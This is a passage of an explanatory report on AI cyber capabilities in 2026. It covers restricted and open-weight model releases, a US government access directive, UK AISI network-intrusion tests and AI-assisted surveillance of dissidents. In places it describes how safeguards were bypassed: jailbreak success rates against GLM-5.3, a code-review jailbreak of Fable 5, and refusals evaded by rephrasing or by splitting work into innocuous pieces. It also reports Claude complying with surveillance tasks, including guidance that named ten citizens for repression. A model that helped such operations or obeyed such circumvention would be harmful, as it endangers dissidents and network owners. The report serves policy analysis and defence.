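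The maker of an open-weight model has most of its influence before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. They also report its critics' reply that safeguards are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai released the files after the testing period under a licence that allows almost any use.

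Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests because Z.ai published the model.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can still monitor requests and close accounts. If the attacker runs the model privately, only the victim's defences remain. In the telecom attack, changing a default password would have closed the reported route to the patient records. Malbear advises companies to assume that attackers have already compromised certain internet-facing servers whose maker no longer supports them, and to watch for hidden connections inside their networks.

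## Restricted release and attacks on states, April to December 2026

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can continue to decide who uses it, whereas the maker of an open-weight model loses that control once it publishes the files. From April 2026 Anthropic, and later OpenAI, withheld their models' strongest cyber abilities from most customers. Governments have a lot to gain from such restrictions because they hold data that other states want. But their attackers include intelligence services, which can steal access to a restricted model, use one built in their own country, or manage with an older one.

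### Who gets access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not offer it to the public. It shared the model with members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders what Anthropic calls "a head start". According to Fortune (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, which could use the model for defensive work and would share what they learned. Roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

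On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic also uses the programme to study what its most capable model can do in an attack before the public gets it.

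Later in June, Anthropic released the same model as the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Attackers without an invitation could not send requests to Mythos Preview in April, but from June they could send them to Fable 5, where only safeguards blocked access to the shared model's cyber abilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore undo much of the restriction on Mythos 5.

Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards block their work. Anthropic requires more proof before it permits more dangerous work.

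OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised attacks on an organisation's own defences. OpenAI says the model beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. So OpenAI is holding back some additional skill, whereas Anthropic mostly restricts the use of skill that Fable 5 already has.

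| Model or programme | Who gets access | Proof | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations from April; about 150 more from June | Work on important software; from June, Anthropic's security requirements | Partners share what they learn |
| Fable 5 | The general public | An ordinary account | Classifiers; 30-day storage of customer data |
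| Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for defensive work; organisations for authorised attacks too | Depending on the tier: identity document, accreditation, internal approval of each test, review with the US government | Stored conversations; classifiers still block some work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number of Daybreak Red customers | Additional identity and account-security checks | The model checks in with OpenAI more often on high-risk requests; extra monitoring for rule-breaking |

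Monitoring creates a risk for honest users, because records of their work show where their systems are weak. In late October OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for finding and fixing flaws, that it would use data from their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Many objected that OpenAI would be training a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Even with those assurances, a government agency might reasonably hesitate, since a foreign company would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in the agency's systems.

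### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models. Developers could choose to let the federal government examine these models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Ten days later the government gave Anthropic a mandatory order.

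At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under export control powers, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented.

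CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It presumably didn't know the nationality of most of its customers, and a business that builds Fable 5 into its own product may serve people from dozens of countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality.

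The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's understanding that officials had learned of a jailbreak, for which they offered verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic describes it, essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It considers narrow jailbreaks currently unavoidable for every provider, and argued that withdrawing a model over one would "essentially halt"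 new releases across the industry. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from this statement by Anthropic, which had just lost its best product. Anyone who has the demonstration can easily check the comparison with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's objection seems strong as a response to what the demonstration showed, since defenders routinely fix code. It is weaker as a response to what officials may have feared, because finding minor flaws in one demonstration doesn't rule out finding serious ones in other code with the same technique, and Fable 5 shares a model with Mythos 5.

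Still, the order was poorly suited to its apparent purpose, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American. A ban on foreigners would have left the jailbreak available to domestic criminals and to any foreign intelligence service with an American accomplice. The ban makes more sense as an attempt to keep a strategic technology in American hands. The government's published statements don't show which aim mattered more.

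The dispute ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, to a few government-approved users, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more widely with the government.

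The new safeguards included the classifier that blocks the disputed technique. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about foreign nationals. The known changes address jailbreaks, although the directive was about nationality.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI first released the model to a small set of approved customers. Vetting was officially voluntary, but within a month of the executive order two leading American developers had held back models at the government's request or command.

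### What the safeguards were holding back by December

On 1 December UK AISI published a test that gives the clearest measure so far of the capabilities that restricted release withholds. The test network, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's earlier network, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete in April, was small and weakly defended and contained a planted route. According to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through.

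Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The institute tested three OpenAI models, which had no human help during the runs.

| Model | Runs in which it solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
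| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, twelve successes in a row give 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this network is above 78%. At the median cost, a hundred attempts would total less than $17,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford.

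Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, several of which favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, so they began much like an intruder who is already inside but has no passwords. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, which presumably made the task harder. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time or different instructions.

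The most important condition for a state-level target is that nobody was watching. Zero Energy had automatic controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. If a team has a chance q of catching the intruder in any given hour, the chance of going unnoticed for t hours is

(1 − q)^t.

Suppose q is 10%. An intruder who needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, has about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours the chance is 20%, and at the speed of its best run, 57%. Real detection isn't this regular, and an agent working fast may be easier to notice. But the example shows why a faster model could be more dangerous to a closely monitored network even if it is no better at hiding.

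Some evidence suggests that models' ability to evade detection hasn't improved much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on average at 52% of evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating. One way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. UK AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra starting access at Zero Energy could explain part of the difference. The institute plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately, which should help to settle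 this.

Ordinary customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with its safeguards on. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who want more of that help. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, must still get past the other safeguards. The December numbers therefore measure what the model offers an attacker who has defeated every safeguard, and are a poor guide to what a new customer can do with it.

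### Two accounts of Mythos and classified systems

American intelligence agencies have also tried Mythos on real government systems. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

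A US official, speaking anonymously, later gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos through Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos was able to exploit them in that time.

The two accounts agree about the speed but disagree about the result. A tester can find a flaw by reading a program's code without accessing a live system, and many flaws are useless to an intruder because another defense blocks their use. Warner's account would mean that almost every classified system had failed completely, while the official's is consistent with an inspection that found many flaws to repair.

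The official's version seems safer to rely on. Warner was briefly relaying something he attributed to someone else, and "found a way into" can easily become "broke into" in the retelling. But the official, whom Finley could not name, had reasons to play the matter down. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from either account how much access the testers gave the model at the start. This matters a great deal because agencies usually keep classified systems apart from the internet.

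The Commerce Department sent its directive the day after Warner spoke. Nothing published shows that his remark or the exercise prompted it. But the exercise makes a strong case for letting defenders try such a model first, because the agencies learned of whatever Mythos found through a test they had agreed to.

### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic justified Glasswing by arguing that other developers would soon match Mythos Preview, perhaps including some less committed to safety, and that defenders should use the time before then. Whether this protects a particular agency depends on two periods. Let G be the number of months until attackers have an equally capable model, and R the number of months the agency needs to repair its systems, both counted from the start of the restricted release. The agency's margin is

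H = G − R.

If H is positive, the repairs are in place before the attackers catch up. Suppose G is six months and consider three invented agencies.

| Agency | Wait for access | Find the flaw | Write the fix | Install it | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses common email software whose maker is a Glasswing partner; updates monthly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| Uses the same software; updates twice a year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
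| Runs a tax system of its own; has no restricted access | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | −5 |

The first agency gains three months through its supplier's work, without any special effort of its own. The second has the same supplier but loses the benefit by installing the fix late. It may even be in danger before the six months are up, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and an ordinary model may be enough to exploit it.

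Restricting release, for however long, doesn't improve the agency's margin on its own tax system, because the agency can't start searching that system with an equally capable model until the attackers have one too. Its margin would still be minus five if G were extended to twelve months. Restriction does postpone the danger, but the agency can use that time only if it has another way to find flaws.

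G has been small in practice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the institute's earlier network, in two of ten attempts. It was a public model and did so within weeks of Mythos Preview, though a public user would have had to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's own researchers estimate that open-weight models had roughly caught up by August, when GLM-5.3 came out, which makes G about four months.

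Forecasts of G may also be too long. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it on its first use. The institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of cyber progress this year.

There is less evidence about R. Anthropic has published how many serious flaws its partners found, but finding 10,000 flaws protects an agency only after someone writes the fixes and the agency installs them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, attacks had not risen comparably, which is roughly what one would expect if defenders had benefited from a head start.

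In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

The simpler explanation for the attackers' use of old weaknesses is that they never needed new ones. Supporters of Glasswing could instead see it as a success, since attackers might have turned to old weaknesses after defenders repaired the new ones. In either case, finding unknown flaws early does little for an organisation that hasn't fixed the known ones.

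### Routes to a state-level target

An attacker who wants help from a restricted model can first try asking for it, and the public record on this approach favours restriction. In September, Anthropic described operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, they used only models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Even the Russian espionage group that scanned more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations used these weaker models.

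The absence is weaker evidence than it looks. Fable 5 was on sale for less than eleven weeks of those nine months. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it chose which cases to publish. Attackers may also not have needed a better model, given how much they did with the ones they had. But a group that attacks military and diplomatic targets would surely have wanted the best model available, so its use of weaker ones is at least mild evidence that the barriers worked.

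GTG-50020, a criminal who previously broke into hotel booking and financial technology companies, began targeting the AI industry in 2026. After stealing keys from one AI company's testing system, the attacker used similar methods on about 30 others in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and Anthropic says they all failed.

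This is encouraging, but a criminal who hits 30 companies in four days is easier to notice than an intelligence service that spends a year on one employee. Anthropic also warns that other groups look for restricted models through suppliers, outside evaluators and the trusted-access programmes. These organisations all have legitimate access and may guard it less well than the developer does.

Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* includes a news item saying that unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos despite its tightly controlled rollout. An item on a news aggregator is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish that anyone used the model in an attack. It is still a reason not to assume that the restriction kept out all unauthorised users.

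Every organisation that joins a programme adds a place from which someone could steal access. If each of n members has an independent chance q of losing control of its access in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1%, a programme of 50 members has a 39% chance of at least one such loss in a year. With 200 members, about the size of Glasswing after June, the chance is 87%. The 1% is invented, and Anthropic's security requirements for new members should lower the real risk per member. But whatever the requirements, a wider programme helps more defenders and is harder to guard. The provider's best protection is to notice strange behaviour on a trusted account quickly, which is one reason for the extra monitoring of GPT-6 Cyber.

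Insiders pose a version of the same problem. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that officials were thinking of insiders as well as customers. Nationality is a crude test for insider risk because it would have excluded every foreign researcher on the staff but not an American recruited by a foreign service.

A state with a capable AI industry doesn't need to steal models because it can build its own. American access rules don't apply to a model that a Chinese company builds and a Chinese agency runs. Restricting access can slow such a rival a little by giving it less to copy. But Zhipu switched from Fable 5 to less protected models, and no access rule affects what a rival's engineers work out for themselves.

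States without such an industry can wait for open-weight models, which trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by an estimated four to seven months. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted model, anyone with enough computing power can get the same level of ability despite the restriction.

Older models are still publicly available, and they are sufficient for attacks on many state-level targets. The attacker in the Mexican breach used models that anyone could buy to break into a federal tax authority. In 2026 an attack that used AI also compromised the European Commission, reportedly with the kind of freely available attack software that the NCSC warned about. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public does not protect a ministry with unsupported servers and reused passwords from such attacks.

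Restricting the release of the best models can, for a while, prevent easy access to abilities that only they have, such as finding an unknown way through a well-built network. The governments that benefit most are therefore those that have already closed the simpler routes into their networks. A poorly defended ministry stays exposed, because attackers can break into it without a restricted model.

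### The case for restriction

The best argument for restriction is that it can be relaxed later, while a release often can't be undone. A company can recall a hosted model almost at once, as Anthropic did in June when it withdrew two models worldwide on the day it received the order, but no one can recall GLM-5.3. If an ability might let intruders into well-defended government networks for $168, delaying its release by a few months has some value, even if the delay only gives the makers of common software time to fix their worst flaws.

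Supporters can also point out that a delay is useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker. A restriction that the best intelligence services can get round will still stop most criminals and lone activists, who also attack governments. The activist who got into 14 European organisations used stolen keys to ordinary models. With the unrestricted form of Mythos 5, the same person might have gone after ministries.

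The argument for restricted release is weakest on how long the restriction stays useful. Each month of restriction helps only if defenders use the time, and the benefit shrinks as rival models catch up. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it describes Glasswing as an urgent attempt to use the abilities for defence before they spread.

### The case for wider access

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the Trump administration in June to lift its directive. According to Finley, they called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason is dangerous while America's adversaries are advancing quickly.

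The letter's two claims are somewhat in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little by using those for 18 days. The stronger point is that an access rule mainly hurts those who obey it, even if both sides could evade it equally well. Honest firms comply on the day the rule takes effect, while attackers use stolen keys, resellers and downloaded models.

Glasswing also leaves out the organizations that attackers can reach most easily, such as city water utilities and state health departments. Its partners maintain widely shared software, but these organizations run older systems and custom programs that nobody at Microsoft or Google is going to scan.

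But access alone might not help them much. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, whereas an agency that lets an agent change its live systems may take down a hospital's records. Small public bodies also often lack the staff to test and install fixes, so a stronger model would add to the list of flaws they already have no time to repair.

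### Allied governments outside the programme

US allies face the same enemies as the United States but have fewer rights to access. All the launch partners Anthropic lists for Glasswing are based in the United States. Allied governments benefit when those companies fix widely used products, but those fixes don't cover the systems the governments built for themselves. To secure those systems, they have to wait for access while attackers catch up, like the hypothetical tax agency above.

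The June directive gave them a second worry. TechLetters argues that Washington can use a single administrative decision to switch off a model it treats as a national security asset, so European users have access only as long as Washington allows it. The newsletter contrasts this with encryption, which states also once tried to restrict. Anyone with the right knowledge could write an encryption program, but building a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of computing power and money.

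This is a serious objection for a ministry that has built a model into its daily defence. Losing the tool for 18 days might not matter much in a quiet month, but it could be disastrous during an intrusion. An ally can reduce the risk by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines, where no foreign official could withdraw it. Such a model would be weaker, but by now it is only some months behind.

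Britain's case shows how uneven the position of allies is. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off a week before OpenAI launched the model. Few other governments have published comparable work. Yet the directive of 12 June made no exception for allies, so as written it also barred the institute's British staff, who are presumably the majority.

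## How civil-society groups document AI-enabled attacks

Governments also attack journalists and activists who live in exile. These people rarely have a security team, and programmes such as Glasswing weren't designed for them. When they suspect an attack, many ask for help from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, the Digital Security Helpline of the digital rights organisation Access Now, or Amnesty International's Security Lab. These groups are good at showing that a particular person was attacked, but they can rarely tell whether the attacker used a language model. That evidence is usually in an AI company's records, and the company often doesn't know who the victim was.

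Much of the work of civil-society groups concerns transnational repression, a government's intimidation or surveillance of critics who live abroad. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, write that the Citizen Lab combines computer science with law, political science and regional expertise, and works independently of governments and companies. This independence is useful because the public record comes mostly from AI companies and security firms. But civil-society groups have their own commitments. Access Now, for example, campaigns on behalf of the kind of people it helps, so it matters that others can check its findings.

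### From a suspicious message to a published finding

An investigation usually starts when someone notices something odd or a company warns them. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes a member of Serbia's student protest movement whom Apple had warned about spyware. Working with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, the Citizen Lab examined traces on the activist's iPhone. It found "high-confidence indicators" that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phone in December 2025 and January 2026. The infection didn't require a click, so the activist would have seen nothing without Apple's warning. The Citizen Lab published the case at the activist's request and left out the name and the exact date.

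The SHARE Foundation documented at least 14 such warnings in Serbia. A warning is strong evidence that someone tried to infect a phone, but investigators have to examine the phone to confirm that the attempt succeeded. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) distinguishes attempted from successful infections. It concludes with high confidence that attackers hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade with Pegasus. It makes a weaker claim about a prosecutor who had received an Apple warning, saying only that such warnings reliably indicate targeting.

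Investigators also compare the web addresses, servers and false identities used in different attacks, because attackers tend to reuse them. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes messages to several targets that used the same addresses and impersonated the same people. The security company Proofpoint had seen the same infrastructure in attacks on other organisations of interest to the Chinese government. Shared infrastructure can show that one group was behind several attacks, but it doesn't identify who paid for them. *Tall Tales* also covers a separate campaign that had been trying since June 2025 to get into the email accounts of journalists who report on China's transnational repression. Citizen Lab notes that these attackers often made mistakes.

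If the phone's owner agrees, another laboratory can then check the result by examining the same data. Deibert (2026), the Citizen Lab's director, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that his group and Amnesty had both contributed to the forensic work on people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018. That work showed that Pegasus had infected the devices of several of Khashoggi's relatives and fellow activists. Access Now's *Between a hack and a hard place*, on Pegasus in Jordan, lists the Citizen Lab, Amnesty's Security Lab and Human Rights Watch among its partners. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could examine the conversations behind its account of GTG-1002.

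### The attacks on two Egyptian journalists

In April 2026 Access Now published an investigation that shows each of these steps. It covers attacks on Mostafa Al-A'sar, a journalist who went into exile after nearly four years as a political prisoner in Egypt, and Ahmed Eltantawy, a former newspaper editor who tried to run for president in 2023 and was later imprisoned. In October 2023 and January 2024, attackers sent them messages that seemed to come from people or services they trusted.

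Al-A'sar entered his login details after receiving a message that appeared to come from Apple. He then received an alert about a login attempt from a distant part of Egypt, stopped and asked for help. CyberScoop reports that he contacted Access Now about a suspicious link from someone who had been discussing a job with him. He was already wary because someone had targeted his phone when Egypt arrested him in 2018. Eltantawy was not fooled, and the attackers got into neither man's accounts.

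Access Now's helpline did the forensic analysis and asked Lookout, a mobile security company, to examine the malware. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, was investigating a similar attack from 2025, in which the attackers did get into a Lebanese journalist's Apple account. Access Now and SMEX found that the campaigns shared infrastructure. The Citizen Lab and Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed the work.

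| Question | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone attack the two Egyptians? | The messages, the infrastructure behind them and a login attempt | Yes, without getting into their accounts |
| Did the same attackers target the Lebanese journalist? | Shared infrastructure and similar impersonation | Likely |
| Who carried out the attacks? | Lookout's analysis of malware and infrastructure | "Most likely" hackers for hire with ties to Bitter, a suspected South Asian espionage group |
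| Which government, if any, hired them? | The victims' profiles, the login attempt from Egypt, Egypt's past use of spyware | Not enough information to say |
| Did the attackers use AI? | None reported | No finding |

Access Now's account does not report any use of AI. The attackers may have used a model to help with their messages, but nothing in the published evidence suggests that they did, and the methods it describes don't require one.

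The words "most likely" are Lookout's, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian Cyber Espionage Group*. Access Now's staff suggested a government client a little more strongly in interviews than in the report. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026) quotes Mohammed Al-Maskati, who directs the helpline, as saying that the choice of victims, the technology and the cost of such services strongly suggest a government was involved, though his team couldn't confirm it technically. It also quotes Ragheb Ghandour of SMEX, who said that governments may hire hackers because the work is cheaper and harder to trace.

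The login attempt is weak evidence by itself, since attackers can make a connection appear to come from another country. An earlier attack on Eltantawy is more telling. The Citizen Lab had found that someone targeted his phone with other commercial spyware only weeks before these messages, and it attributed that attack to the Egyptian authorities. This suggests that the government was interested in him at the time, but it doesn't show that it hired this group.

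### Why a phone rarely reveals a model

Forensic methods work because spyware leaves traces on a phone and attackers reuse servers. A model that helped write a deceptive message normally leaves no such evidence, since the victim receives only the finished text.

One of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report shows how the text of a message can mislead analysts about who sent it. An operator in China who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. If a recipient had taken the messages to a helpline, its analysts would have seen fluent Syrian Arabic and might reasonably have looked for a Syrian sender.

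A person who receives a deceptive message usually has only the message and a link, but investigators occasionally find better evidence of AI use. Microsoft and Google saw signs of a model in attackers' code, and Gambit could read the attacker's conversations with the model in the Mexican breach because the attacker had left them exposed.

AI companies have the opposite problem, because they can read the requests but often can't see what happened afterwards. In February 2026 OpenAI described an unusual case where it could see some of both. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) reports that a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT almost as a diary of a campaign against dissidents. OpenAI's investigators matched the entries to real incidents, including a fabricated obituary. CyberScoop reports that the documents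 suggested an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account, so it might have seen almost nothing of the operation if this official hadn't written about it there.

The official also asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* reports that the campaign apparently went ahead, probably with Chinese models running locally. So a refusal in a provider's records doesn't mean the target was safe.

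### The surveillance cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September report covers intrusions and, in a separate chapter, surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. Most of the surveillance operators either collected what people had posted online or in large chat groups and had Claude sort it, or had Claude write surveillance software, and they didn't need to break into a phone. The table gives the main cases.

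| Suspected operator | Use of Claude | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Building a system that intercepts calls and messages | Users of about 25 million SIM cards |
| Two units linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies | Building surveillance tools; analysing 155,216 tweets | 6,388 Iranians profiled in one year, by one unit's own claim; 39 opposition and diaspora accounts picked out |
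| Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiling and contacting people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units | Possible informants, some with relatives in Xinjiang; Uyghur journalists abroad |
| A China-based religious affairs desk | Writing files on religious figures across Asia | Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members |
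| Users linked to Chinese local police and state security | Daily reports on dissidents; guidance on suppressing complaints | Ten private citizens named for "control"; organisers of events abroad |
| A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Scoring 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity | Dissidents, minorities and foreign media |
| S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by place and politics | No evidence of use beyond a pilot |

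Claude's refusals failed most clearly in a Chinese case. A user whom Anthropic links to a police academy asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but when the user asked in a different way, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by the measures to take against them. The measures included stopping people from filing official complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

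The attacker in the Mexican breach also got past refusals by retrying, but a government agency can repair its servers afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say what happened to the ten people. In another of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic admits its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the findings to train its models.

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools, including a browser add-on that posed as a guide to prayer times and collected people's identities from social networks. A separate Iranian attacker, who built malware to spy on people inside Iran, split the work into web-development jobs that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the attacker's openly malicious requests but was less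 consistent in refusing the smaller jobs. This is unsurprising because code for a page that displays someone's file looks much the same whether it is for a hospital or a secret police force.

The Malian system affects by far the most people. Its builder used Claude as what Anthropic calls the primary engineering workforce. The software covers all three of the country's mobile networks and can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and write an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the builder removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the files at the operator's request.

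Anthropic banned the builder's account, so the builder could no longer use Claude to improve the software. But the ban did not affect the finished system, which the intelligence service runs on its own machines with local models. To protect Malians, Anthropic would have had to notice the project while the builder was still writing the code.

The Chinese religious affairs unit illustrates how much labour a model can replace. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. In the Iranian case, a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 155,216 tweets would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks.

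Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The targeted communities are familiar, but lower costs may lead governments to monitor less prominent people within them. The religious affairs desk kept files on cardinals and on private citizens, who might not have been worth an analyst's time before.

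The S2T case has some outside support. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked brochure to describe an S2T product that closely matches the activity Anthropic saw. For most of the other cases, Anthropic is the only source. CP24's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports Anthropic's warning that governments increasingly use AI to spy on minorities and dissidents. A set of cases chosen for being notable can't establish that trend, though it may well be real.

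### What three Citizen Lab researchers propose

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Just Security, 12 October 2026) and called on the leading AI companies to act. The anoni.net community summarised their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

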